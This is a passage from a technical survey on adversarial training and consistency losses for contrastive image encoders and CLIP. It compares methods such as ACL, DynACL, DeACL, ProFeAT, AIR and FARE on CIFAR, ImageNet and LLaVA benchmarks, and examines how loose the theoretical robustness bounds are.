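- *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports fairly high robustness to both kinds of attack when a network trains on both at the same time. Training on one kind after the other worked less well. The study needed people to label the changed images, because the earlier automated method gave some of them the wrong label.

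A method that trains without labels cannot use the second remedy. Contrastive learning uses augmentations, so it may benefit from the first, but the MNIST experiments do not test this.

### Choosing λ and the radius

The radius determines which inputs should have similar representations, and λ determines how strongly training enforces this. The two are interchangeable for very small perturbations, but they have different effects at larger radii.

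If images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, an encoder could in principle keep its output constant within ε of every image and still separate the classes perfectly. If two images of different classes are less than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both. The distance between their representations is then at most the sum of their largest displacements. Any boundary between the representations must therefore lie within the largest displacement of at least one of them, so the margin condition fails for that image whatever the value of λ.

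In practice, accuracy can fall before the radius reaches this point. Some features that help separate classes also change under small perturbations, and a high λ can lead the encoder to suppress them. The table gives invented values for one image.

| Weight λ | Largest displacement | Tolerance | Label under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 | Can change |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Safe |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Can change |

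Raising λ makes the classifier more robust as long as displacement falls proportionally faster than tolerance. Once tolerance falls faster, raising λ further makes the classifier less robust, even though the consistency loss keeps falling. Images that were already close to a boundary may also cross it, which lowers clean accuracy.

The best weight also depends on the amount of data. When Liu and colleagues trained their auto-encoder, the best weight on their adversarial contrastive loss was 0.15 with 10% of CIFAR-10 and 10 with all of it. Clean accuracy was about 79% in both cases, but accuracy under ten-step PGD rose from 12% to 48%.

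In *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Zou and Liu (2023) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Doubling the PGD radius from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered clean accuracy from 75.7% to 53.1%. This is only a rough estimate of the effect, because some of their other results at a radius of 0.02 differ by 12 points after a minor change in settings.

### Bounds from pre-training loss to later risk

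Several theorems bound a downstream classifier's loss under attack by a quantity that researchers can measure during pre-training. If these bounds were tight, researchers could use them to judge an encoder before choosing a task. The existing bounds suggest that some robustness carries over to the classifier, but they are far too loose to predict how much.

#### Bounds from displacement

Nern and colleagues prove that an attack raises the average classification loss by at most

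2 × (length of the longest weight vector) × (average largest displacement)

plus a small allowance for estimating the averages from a sample. The theorem makes no assumption about how the encoder was trained. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, the limit is 2 × 4.4 × 0.98, or 8.6, whereas the measured increase was 0.74. Over the six combinations in the earlier table, the limit was between 12 and 55 times the measured increase. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so a limit of 8.6 does not rule out a classifier that fails completely.

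According to the formula, keeping the classifier's weights small should limit the increase in loss. A penalty on the weights cut the length of the longest weight vector from 4.4 to 2.1 and the measured increase in loss from 0.74 to 0.46. A smaller increase does not necessarily mean that fewer labels change, because shrinking all the weights by the same factor reduces the increase without changing the tolerance.

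The bound also requires the encoder to stay frozen. When Nern and colleagues fine-tuned the whole CIFAR-100 encoder on clean CIFAR-10 images, the average displacement rose from 0.98 to 8.93. Clean accuracy rose from 70.9% to 94.2%, but robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 3.9%.

#### Bounds from the contrastive loss

Zou and Liu start from a contrastive loss under attack. Their theorem assumes that every input belongs to a hidden class, that a positive pair consists of two independent inputs from the same class, and that later tasks use these same classes. For tasks with two classes, it gives:

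R ≤ (A − p)/(1 − p) + G

R is the average loss of the later classifier under attack, and A is the contrastive loss under attack. p is the probability that two randomly drawn inputs share a class, and G allows for the limited number of training examples. The classifier uses the average representation of each class as that class's weight vector.

Without G, the bound could be useful. With ten equally common classes, p is 0.1, so a contrastive loss of 0.3 gives a limit of 0.22. The losses considered are at least 1 for every wrong answer, so at most 22% of answers would be wrong under attack.

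A short calculation, which is not in the paper, connects this to the consistency loss. For unit vectors and the hinge loss, which the theorem covers, a displacement of D raises the contrastive loss by at most 2D. A clean contrastive loss of 0.15 and an average largest displacement of 0.075 therefore give A ≤ 0.3. This supports training on the sum of the two terms, as the basic objective does. For InfoNCE, the factor is 2/τ, or about 29 at a temperature of 0.07, so the displacement would have to be much smaller to give the same bound.

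The term G removes most of the bound's practical value. A bound above 1 doesn't guarantee any accuracy, and G grows with the square of the product of the layers' norms. One example is a fully connected network with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 units and 128 outputs, trained on 50,000 images with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Even if each weight matrix had a Frobenius norm of 1, which is very small, the main part of G would be about 135,000 times an unspecified constant.

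The assumption about positive pairs is also unrealistic. Two crops of one photograph are much more alike than two independent photographs of the same class, so a low loss on crops does not imply a low value of A.

*Robust Contrastive Learning With Theory Guarantee* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2023) also assumes that positive pairs share only a class. It bounds the average square root of the classification loss under attack. This square root is at least 0.83 for every wrong answer, so a bound above 0.83 guarantees nothing about accuracy.

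One of their bounds adds the following term to the contrastive loss under attack:

(1 + e^(2/τ)) × V

V measures how much the distributions of clean and perturbed representations differ, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they do not overlap. At a temperature of 0.5, the factor in front of V is about 56, so even if the rest of the bound were zero, V would have to be below 0.015. At that value, the best possible detector could tell clean from perturbed representations only 50.4% of the time. At a temperature of 0.07, the factor is about 2.6 trillion.

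V can be large even when the consistency loss is small. If an attack moves every representation slightly outside the region that clean inputs occupy, the clean and attacked distributions do not overlap, so V is 2 no matter how small the movement is.

A second bound by Tran and colleagues uses the clean contrastive loss and includes a term that accounts for the number of training examples. This term is roughly the number of encoder parameters divided by twice the square root of the number of examples, multiplied by a logarithm that usually exceeds 1. For 11 million parameters and 50,000 examples, the term is at least 24,000. The bound takes the square root of this term, so the limit is still above 150.

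Liu and colleagues' bound, given in full earlier, multiplies a limit on displacement by a Lipschitz constant of the later classifier's loss. In their proof, they take this constant to be C × e^B, where B is the largest loss the classifier can have and C is the Lipschitz constant of the auto-encoder's decoder. If B is 5 and C is 1, the constant is about 148. An attack then can't raise the loss by more than 5, so the bound is informative only for displacements below 5/148, or about 0.034. For a linear classifier, Nern and colleagues' factor of 2 and the length of the weight vectors can replace the exponential factor.

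#### A result for a simplified model of data

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) analyses a data model in which each input is a mixture of a few hidden features plus noise. At a suitable attack radius, some encoders minimise the clean pre-training loss but leave a later classifier vulnerable to attack. An encoder that minimises the adversarial pre-training loss passes its robustness on to the classifier if each of the encoder's hidden units responds to a single feature.

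This explains how robustness could carry over to a new task even if the encoder never saw that task's labels. An attacker can no longer change a unit's output by combining many small changes to unrelated features. Robustness carries over only if the new task uses the same hidden features, mixed into the input in the same way.

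## Does it make contrastively trained encoders more robust?

Training on adversarial perturbations makes contrastive encoders far more robust, but a separate consistency loss is not always the main reason. Encoders trained with the methods in this section correctly classify 23% to 52% of CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Most of these methods use perturbed images in the contrastive loss itself. Adding a separate regularisation term to one such method raised robust accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points. The consistency loss matters much more in methods that replace the contrastive loss with a frozen teacher, where it raises robust accuracy by up to about 25 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

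Without adversarial training, contrastive encoders have almost no robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tested SimCLR and six other encoders trained without labels on CIFAR-10. In one PGD setting, none classified more than 0.03% of images correctly, and an ordinary supervised encoder scored 0%.

### Perturbed images inside the contrastive loss

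In the formulas below, x₁ and x₂ are two augmented views of an image, and x₁′ and x₂′ are their perturbed copies. C(a, b) is the InfoNCE loss with query a and positive b.

RoCL, the method of Kim and colleagues, uses the loss

C(x₁, {x₂, x₁′}) + λ C(x₁′, x₂)

The search for x₁′ maximises C(x₁′, x₂). RoCL's first term has two positives and adds their weights before taking the logarithm, so training pulls harder on whichever positive is already closer. At a temperature of 0.5, a positive with a similarity of 0.9 gets about six times the pull of one with a similarity of zero. A squared displacement penalty instead pulls harder on the positive that is farther away. RoCL's second term partly compensates, because x₂ is its only positive.

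ACL, the method of Jiang and colleagues, uses the loss

C(x₁, x₂) + C(x₁′, x₂′)

The two terms share all the network's weights except those for batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from the current batch. Later tasks use the version of the network with the adversarial statistics.

ACL never compares an image with its own perturbed copy, but it can still limit displacement indirectly. Suppose every perturbed copy of x₁ has a representation within a distance D of the representation of every perturbed copy of x₂. The allowed perturbations include zero, so the representations of the clean x₁ and any perturbed copy of it are both within D of the representation of the clean x₂, and therefore at most 2D apart. The limit is loose because two different crops of a photograph rarely have the same representation.

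Three later methods change which images the contrastive loss compares:

- **AdvCL**, from *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021), adds a view that keeps only the fine detail of the image. It also trains the encoder to predict pseudo-labels, which are cluster assignments that stand in for class labels. The clusters come from a second encoder trained on ImageNet.
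- **ASCL**, from Li, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial supervised contrastive learning*, uses class labels, so all images of a class are positives for each other. It compares augmented images with perturbed copies of the original images. Li and colleagues argue that the attacker will perturb ordinary images, so robustness on heavily augmented ones may not carry over.
- **DynACL**, from Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, keeps the two terms of ACL but weakens the augmentations every 50 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). At the same time, it moves weight from the clean term to the adversarial term. A variant called DynACL++ then briefly trains the encoder on pseudo-labels that come from its own clusters.

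### Methods with a separate term

DeACL splits training into two stages. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, first train an ordinary SimCLR encoder, which they freeze and use as a teacher. They then train a second encoder f, the student, with the loss

[1 − cos(f(x), z)] + λ [1 − cos(f(x′), f(x))]

Here z is the teacher's vector for the clean image, and λ is 2. The first term trains the student to match the teacher on clean images, which prevents collapse without negatives. The second term is the cosine consistency loss. The search looks for the x′ whose student vector is furthest from z, which may not be the x′ whose vector is furthest from f(x).

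*ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024) extends DeACL by applying both terms twice, once to the encoder's features and once to the output of a projection head. It takes the head from the teacher and keeps it frozen. The student receives strongly augmented images, and the teacher receives only mild crops.

Adversarial invariant regularisation, or AIR, is an extra term for ACL and similar methods. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, compute it in four steps:

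1. Augment each image in two ways, and find a perturbed copy of each view.
2. Measure the cosine between each perturbed view and its clean version, and the cosine between each perturbed view and the original image.
3. Divide the exponential of each cosine, scaled by the temperature, by the total for the batch. This gives each image two shares. Multiply them together.
4. Penalise the difference between the products for the two augmentations, using the formula for KL divergence.

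AIR makes an image's stability, relative to the rest of the batch, the same under different augmentations, but it does not penalise displacement. If every cosine in step 2 were 0.5, the products for the two augmentations would be equal and AIR would be zero, although each perturbation would have turned the representation by 60 degrees.

### CIFAR-10 results

Researchers commonly test an encoder's robustness in two ways. In linear evaluation, they freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on clean labelled images, and attack the combined network. In adversarial fine-tuning, they start from the encoder's weights and train the whole network on perturbed labelled images.

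The table gives accuracy in per cent at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. ResNet-18 is a standard image network with 11 million parameters, and WideResNet-34-10 is a larger one with 46 million. Scores are comparable only within a paper, because training and test settings differ between papers.

| Paper | Method | Encoder | Linear: clean | Linear: AutoAttack | Fine-tuned: clean | Fine-tuned: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
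| Luo and colleagues | Supervised | ResNet-18 | 84.35 | 46.23 | 80.23 | 48.96 |
| | RoCL | ResNet-18 | 77.90 | 26.12 | 78.51 | 45.02 |
| | ACL | ResNet-18 | 79.32 | 37.62 | 82.11 | 49.46 |
| | AdvCL without ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 73.23 | 37.46 | 82.31 | 48.58 |
| | DynACL | ResNet-18 | 77.41 | 45.04 | 81.84 | 50.54 |
| | DynACL++ | ResNet-18 | 79.81 | 46.46 | 81.94 | 50.31 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Supervised | ResNet-18 | – | – | 79.86 | 46.19 |
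| | RoCL | ResNet-18 | 79.90 | 23.38 | 81.01 | 47.88 |
| | ACL | ResNet-18 | 77.88 | 39.13 | 82.19 | 49.27 |
| | AdvCL | ResNet-18 | 80.85 | 42.57 | 83.62 | 49.77 |
| | DeACL | ResNet-18 | 80.17 | 45.31 | 83.95 | 50.39 |
| Xu and colleagues | ACL | ResNet-18 | 78.27 | 37.39 | 82.14 | 49.42 |
| | ACL with AIR | ResNet-18 | 80.03 | 38.89 | 82.42 | 49.84 |
| | DynACL | ResNet-18 | 75.39 | 45.05 | 81.86 | 50.52 |
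| | DynACL with AIR | ResNet-18 | 78.08 | 45.17 | 82.14 | 50.60 |
| Addepalli and colleagues | Supervised (TRADES) | ResNet-18 | 83.74 | 47.60 | – | – |
| | DeACL | ResNet-18 | 80.05 | 48.15 | – | – |
| | ProFeAT | ResNet-18 | 81.68 | 47.02 | – | – |
| | Supervised (TRADES) | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.50 | 51.59 | – | – |
| | DeACL | WideResNet-34-10 | 83.83 | 48.85 | – | – |
| | ProFeAT | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.62 | 51.95 | – | – |

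The same method can score differently from one paper to the next. Under linear evaluation, RoCL varies by 2.7 points of robust accuracy and DeACL by 2.8, partly because Addepalli and colleagues trained their own teacher for DeACL. AdvCL varies by 5.1 points because Luo and colleagues replaced its ImageNet-trained encoder with one trained only on CIFAR-10. These differences are larger than the gain from AIR, so that gain can only be measured by comparing results within a paper.

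### Switching the extra term on and off

Xu and colleagues tested AIR together with a similar term that uses only clean images. The table gives linear evaluation results for ACL on CIFAR-10, with each active term weighted at 0.5.

| Clean-image term | Adversarial term | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 78.27% | 37.39% |
| On | Off | 78.97% | 37.51% |
| Off | On | 79.96% | 38.70% |
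| On | On | 80.03% | 38.89% |

With the clean-image term on, the adversarial term adds 1.38 points of robust accuracy and 1.06 points of clean accuracy. This is a better comparison than one with the first row, because that row's scores match those of weights that Xu and colleagues downloaded from the ACL project instead of training themselves.

They fine-tuned each encoder three times but did not repeat the much longer pre-training, so their reported spread, usually 0.1 points or less, leaves out the variation between pre-training runs. Their results with other settings are some evidence that the gain is not due to chance. They tried weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for each term, or 16 combinations in all. Robust accuracy was between 37.04% and 37.55% for the four combinations without the adversarial term, and between 38.24% and 38.89% for the twelve with it.

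AIR adds much less to DynACL. With both terms on, robust accuracy under linear evaluation rises by only 0.12 points on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rises by 2.69 points from a baseline of 75.39%, but Luo and colleagues reported 77.41% for DynACL, which would make the gain only 0.67 points.

These experiments test AIR, not a plain displacement penalty. DyCo-CL's ablation tests a displacement penalty on top of a contrastive loss, but it measures few-shot accuracy without an attack.

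#### The consistency loss with a frozen teacher

Experiments with a teacher give more direct evidence. Addepalli and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 students on CIFAR-100 and measured robustness with GAMA, an attack that is faster than AutoAttack and gives similar results. Their SimCLR teacher had 70.9% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

A student trained only to copy the teacher on clean images had 64.9% clean accuracy. A second student, also trained with DeACL's consistency loss, had 50.7% clean accuracy and 24.6% robust accuracy. Addepalli and colleagues do not give the first student's robust accuracy, but it is probably close to the teacher's 0% because that student never trained on perturbed images. If so, the consistency loss raised robust accuracy by about 25 points and lowered clean accuracy by 14 points.

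A further ablation moves the losses between the encoder's features and the projected output. "Copying" means matching the teacher on clean images.

| Loss on the features | Loss on the projected output | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and consistency | Copying and consistency | 61.05% | 27.41% |
| Copying and consistency | Copying | 61.69% | 26.40% |
| Copying | Copying and consistency | 62.24% | 25.97% |
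| Copying and consistency | None | 55.35% | 27.86% |
| None | Copying and consistency | 59.65% | 26.90% |
| Consistency | Copying | 59.72% | 1.38% |

Removing the consistency loss only from the features lowers robust accuracy by 1.44 points, and removing it only from the projected output lowers it by 1.01 points. Each loss is therefore mostly redundant when the other is present. Addepalli and colleagues report no repeated runs for these ablations, so differences of about a point are uncertain.

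The projection head does not seem to hide much instability in the encoder here. Applying both losses only to the projected output makes the encoder just 0.96 points less robust than applying both only to the features. However, the head is frozen, so it cannot learn to shrink unstable coordinates. A head trained along with the encoder, as in DyCo-CL, could behave differently.

The student in the last row has a consistency loss on exactly the features that the classifier uses, yet it has almost no robustness. Changing the weight of the loss did not help. Clean accuracy was 67.3% and robust accuracy 0.5% at a weight of 1, 31.3% and 7.8% at a weight of 10, and 8.2% and 2.6% at a weight of 100. Addepalli and colleagues describe the outcome at high weights as collapse.

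The added vector described in the previous section may explain this, because it makes every cosine displacement small without making a later classifier more robust. The projection head can still use the small differences that remain between images, so the student can copy the teacher on clean images. Copying the teacher's features directly prevents this workaround, because the student's features must then be as far apart as the teacher's.

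Robustness also depends on which vector the loss compares the perturbed image with. When Addepalli and colleagues used the teacher's vector instead of the student's own clean vector, robust accuracy fell from 27.41% to 22.40%, although clean accuracy rose from 61.05% to 65.34%. Zhang and colleagues also found that comparing the perturbed image directly with the teacher worked less well. The teacher is a non-robust encoder, so matching its vectors closely may require the student to keep some of the same fragile features.

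By contrast, what the search maximised made little difference. Addepalli and colleagues tried eight versions, which maximised distance to the teacher, to the student's clean vector, or to both, and robust accuracy stayed between 26.62% and 27.44%. Searching only for the largest feature displacement gave the lowest figure. DyCo-CL's search also maximises something other than displacement, and these results suggest that this mismatch need not do much harm.

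### Other training settings

Ordinary training choices often change robust accuracy more than AIR does. Zhang and colleagues varied the second stage of DeACL on CIFAR-10 while keeping the basic method.

| Change to the second stage | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 45.31% |
| Start the student from random weights | 44.63% |
| Add a projection head | 42.48% |
| Reduce weight decay from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ | 34.77% |
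| Add a contrastive loss | 34.18% |
| Use strong augmentation on clean images only | 34.47% |
| Use strong augmentation on perturbed images only | 7.62% |
| Use strong augmentation on both | 6.93% |

Some of DeACL's advantage over RoCL and ACL may come from better weight decay settings rather than from the consistency loss. Weight decay penalises large network weights, and contrastive learning usually works best with much less of it than supervised adversarial training does. RoCL and ACL use 10⁻⁶, which is far too low for DeACL's second stage.

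Adding a contrastive loss to the second stage lowers robust accuracy by 11 points, which suggests that a contrastive loss can reduce robustness when a teacher already keeps images apart.

Contrastive learning needs strong augmentation to group images of the same class, but Luo and colleagues explain that it also harms robustness. Heavily cropped and recoloured training images look less like test images, so robustness on the training images carries over less well. The gap between training and test images, measured by a standard statistical distance, was about six times as large with contrastive augmentations as with the mild ones used in supervised adversarial training.

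Strong augmentation can also make it impossible to separate the classes robustly. With mild augmentation, CIFAR-10 training images from different classes always differ by more than 16/255 in ℓ∞ norm, which is twice the perturbation radius. Strong augmentation reduces the smallest difference to close to zero. For example, small crops from two photographs of different classes can be identical if both photographs contain a completely black area.

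Using a fixed medium augmentation strength raised ACL's robust accuracy from 37.62% to 41.79%. DynACL, which gradually changes the augmentation from strong to weak, reached 45.04%, 7.42 points above the original ACL, without a separate consistency loss.

### What remains after fine-tuning the encoder

Adversarial fine-tuning removes most of the difference between contrastive methods. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, robust accuracy under linear evaluation ranges from 26.1% for RoCL to 46.5% for DynACL++. After fine-tuning, it ranges only from 45.0% to 50.5%. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, DeACL's lead over RoCL shrinks from 21.9 points to 2.5.

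Labelled adversarial training can therefore provide most of the robustness that a weaker pre-training method lacks. Linear evaluation is the better test of the encoder itself, but the differences between pre-training methods will be much smaller for a user who fine-tunes the whole network.

AIR's effect is less regular. The table shows the gain in AutoAttack accuracy from adding both of Xu and colleagues' terms. STL-10 is the set of small photographs introduced earlier.

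| Dataset | Method | Gain with a frozen encoder | Gain after adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ACL | 1.50 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | DynACL | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACL | 0.36 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | DynACL | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| STL-10 | ACL | 1.14 | 0.54 |
| STL-10 | DynACL | 1.17 | 2.46 |

On CIFAR-10, less than a third of ACL's gain remains after fine-tuning, but the average gain across all six cases is about 0.9 points both before and after. All six gains are positive, though with only one pre-trained encoder per case, it is hard to say why some grow and others shrink.

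### Supervised adversarial training at a similar cost

Contrastive adversarial training takes a lot of compute because contrastive learning typically needs about 1,000 epochs and each attack step adds another pass through the network. DeACL needs less because it runs the long contrastive stage without attacks.

Addepalli and colleagues estimated the computation each method needs, in passes through the training set, including attack steps and the training of any teacher. Zhang and colleagues measured the training time of some of the same methods in GPU-days, the number of days training would take on one graphics processor.

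| Method | Passes through the training set | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (TRADES) | 1,210 | – |
| DeACL | 1,700 | 0.45 |
| ProFeAT | 1,800 | – |
| RoCL | 6,000 | 3.18 |
| ACL | 12,000 | 2.65 |
| DynACL | 12,000 | – |
| AdvCL | 13,000 | 12.60 |

RoCL needs half as many passes as ACL but took more GPU-days, so the number of passes is only a rough guide to GPU time. Luo and colleagues timed DynACL at 29.4 hours on one graphics card, compared with 32.7 for ACL and 105 for AdvCL.

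ProFeAT and TRADES are the closest match in compute, although ProFeAT still needs about 50% more passes. With the WideResNet, ProFeAT leads by 2.12 points in clean accuracy and 0.36 in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and by 1.21 and 1.09 points on CIFAR-100. With the smaller ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it trails by 2.06 points in clean accuracy and 0.58 in robust accuracy.

ProFeAT's scores are averages over three runs, and its robust accuracy with the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 0.19. Addepalli and colleagues give no spread for TRADES, so the 0.36-point gap between the two methods could easily be chance. With roughly similar compute, the two are about equally robust on CIFAR-10.

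Training the supervised model for more epochs would not necessarily be a fair way to make up the remaining difference in computing time. Luo and colleagues found that the test robustness of supervised training began to fall after about 100 epochs and eventually dropped by 12%, whereas DynACL's kept rising even over 2,000 epochs. A larger supervised model might make better use of the extra computing time.

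The case is weaker for methods such as ACL and DynACL, which need about ten times as many passes. DynACL followed by adversarial fine-tuning reaches 50.54%, against 48.96% for the supervised baseline of Luo and colleagues. Adversarial fine-tuning is a form of supervised adversarial training, so the 1.58-point gain requires the compute for pretraining in addition to the compute for supervised training.

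ACL's measured gain depends on the quality of the supervised baseline. Zhang and colleagues use a baseline of 46.19%, the same value as in the AdvCL paper, and ACL beats it by 3.08 points after fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues tuned their baseline more carefully, and ACL beats it by only 0.50 points.

#### When labels are scarce

Linear evaluation still trains the classifier on the labels of all 50,000 images, so it does not test how many labels a method saves. Luo and colleagues also tested DynACL++ with labels for only 1% of the images. They fine-tuned the encoder on the labelled images, used it to guess labels for the rest, and then ran adversarial training on the whole set. The resulting model had 76.8% clean accuracy and 46.95% AutoAttack accuracy, the latter about two points below their supervised baseline trained with every label.

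Under twenty-step PGD, it scored 51.3% with 1% of the labels, while UAT++, an earlier method for partly labelled data, scored 30.5%. With 10% of the labels, the scores were much closer, at 53.0% and 50.4%. Luo and colleagues took the UAT++ scores from the ACL paper because the UAT++ code was not public. Even so, the larger gap with 1% of the labels suggests that contrastive pre-training is most useful when very few images have labels.

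#### Transfer to other images

Addepalli and colleagues also tested whether robustness carries over to a new dataset. They trained WideResNet encoders on CIFAR-10, froze them, and trained linear classifiers on STL-10. ProFeAT had an AutoAttack accuracy of 31.65%, compared with 30.49% for TRADES and 28.43% for DeACL. With encoders trained on CIFAR-100, ProFeAT had 19.46%, TRADES 11.26% and DeACL 13.49%.

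All three methods lose much of their robustness on the new images. The advantage over supervised training is larger in the second case, perhaps because labels for 100 fine-grained classes lead an encoder to drop features that are required for a different task.

### Larger encoders and recent work

DeACL's loss is still used to make existing encoders robust. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) uses it because it needs no labels, isn't tied to a particular downstream task, and takes much less computation than adversarial training from scratch. The study fine-tunes a copy of a pre-trained encoder, with the original as teacher and a consistency weight of 2. Researchers also continue to propose new contrastive defences, such as *C-LEAD* (2025).

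A larger encoder does not guarantee more robustness. On CIFAR-100, Addepalli and colleagues trained ProFeAT with a vision transformer, an attention-based network with 86 million parameters, using a teacher trained on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was higher than the WideResNet's (65.1% compared with 61.1%), but its accuracy under AutoAttack was lower (21.5% compared with 26.8%).

Most of these experiments use images of 32 by 32 pixels. Xu and colleagues also trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 256 by 256 pixels. On Imagenette, AIR raised the robust accuracy of DynACL from 57.2% to 58.3% with a ResNet-18, and from 59.0% to 60.1% with the larger ResNet-50. Xu and colleagues considered training on the full ImageNet-21K collection impractical with limited computing resources.

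The best supervised classifiers are now far ahead on CIFAR-10, so matching TRADES on a WideResNet no longer means matching the best supervised defences. ProFeAT's 51.95% is the highest linear evaluation score in the table above, while the classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked in 2024 had a robust accuracy of about 74%. This comparison does not control for computational resources, and it does not show that labels account for the gap.

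## Does it make existing encoders such as CLIP more robust?

OpenAI trained CLIP's image and text encoders contrastively on 400 million image-text pairs. People use CLIP for zero-shot classification, and vision-language models such as LLaVA use its image encoder.

A consistency loss makes CLIP much more robust, without labels and with little computation. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, attacks cut the original encoder's average accuracy on 13 datasets from 73.1% to zero. After fine-tuning with such a loss, the encoder keeps 45.9% accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy falls to 61.1%. Encoders trained from the start on perturbed web images and their captions are even more robust, though strong attacks also greatly reduce their accuracy.

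### How FARE works

Schlarmann and colleagues call their method FARE. It fine-tunes a copy f of CLIP's image encoder and keeps the original, f₀, frozen. For an image x, the loss is:

L(x) = max ‖f(x + r) − f₀(x)‖₂², where the maximum runs over all r with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

They train for two epochs on ImageNet images with ten-step PGD, which takes about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP.

A low FARE loss limits displacement, but the loss also penalises any move away from the original encoder, even one that would make the new encoder more stable. Addepalli and colleagues tested the same choice of target in their teacher experiments and found that it raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy.

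As noted earlier, the frozen target also prevents collapse, because a constant encoder cannot match vectors that differ from image to image.

Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a small distance from the original vector preserves the similarity between an image and any text vector t:

|cos(f(x), t) − cos(f₀(x), t)| ≤ 2‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖₂ / max(‖f(x)‖₂, ‖f₀(x)‖₂)

If the two vectors are 0.2 apart and the longer one has length 10, no similarity changes by more than 0.04. The inequality holds for any two image vectors, so it also applies to an attacked image, with f(x + r) in place of f(x).

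### Zero-shot accuracy compared with TeCoA

TeCoA (Mao et al., 2023) perturbs labelled ImageNet images to make CLIP misclassify them, and trains the image encoder to match each perturbed image with the description of its correct class. Schlarmann et al. argue that this can distort the vectors of images from classes outside ImageNet, because training uses only the ImageNet descriptions.

The comparison used CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder and the first two attacks of AutoAttack. In the table, FARE-4 means FARE with a training radius of 4/255, and the other names follow the same pattern. The averages cover 13 datasets not used to train either method.

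| Encoder | Average: clean | Average: 2/255 | Average: 4/255 | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA-2 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 80.2% | 62.3% |
| FARE-2 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 74.2% | 46.1% |
| TeCoA-4 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 75.2% | 60.6% |
| FARE-4 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 70.4% | 52.4% |

TeCoA is better on ImageNet, where it was trained with the labels. On the other datasets, FARE-4 and TeCoA-2 are the fairest pair to compare because their clean accuracy is nearly equal, and FARE-4 is more robust at both radii.

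At the same training radius, FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is that it preserves more clean accuracy. FARE-4's half-point lead over TeCoA-4 in average accuracy under attack at 4/255 comes entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images. FARE-4 scores 50.2% on PCAM under attack and 50.0% on its clean images, about what an encoder would score by giving every image the same answer. Without PCAM, both methods average about 31% under attack.

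FARE gives up more robustness on a smaller encoder. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, used both methods to train CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder at a radius of 1/255 and averaged the results over 14 datasets. Under AutoAttack at that radius, FARE scored 21.0% and TeCoA 32.2%. FARE's clean accuracy was 59.5%, close to the original CLIP's 62.0%, while TeCoA's was 51.4%. They did not train FARE at a larger radius, which might have closed the robustness gap but lowered clean accuracy.

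Robustness to small pixel changes may not extend to natural variation in images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests vision-language models on classification, segmentation and question answering under such variation, and finds that robust CLIP does worse than the original CLIP in most cases.

### Captions and questions

FARE keeps the new vectors close to the old ones, so a user can put the robust encoder into LLaVA without retraining the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this on COCO, a set of photographs with captions, and VQAv2, a set of questions about images. They attacked the complete model, using gradients that pass through both the language model and the encoder.

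Caption quality is measured in CIDEr, a score for agreement with human captions that can exceed 100.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions: clean | Captions: 2/255 | Captions: 4/255 | Questions: clean | Questions: 2/255 | Questions: 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
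| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

FARE's advantage is larger for captions than for questions. On questions, TeCoA-4 is slightly more robust than FARE-4 but 5.1 points worse on clean images. Even with FARE-4, an attack at 4/255 lowers the caption score by 60%.

Robust encoders also make LLaVA more likely to report objects that are not in the picture. On POPE, which tests for this error (higher is better), LLaVA scored 84.5 with the original CLIP, 80.8 with FARE-2, 76.3 with FARE-4 and 72.2 with TeCoA-4.

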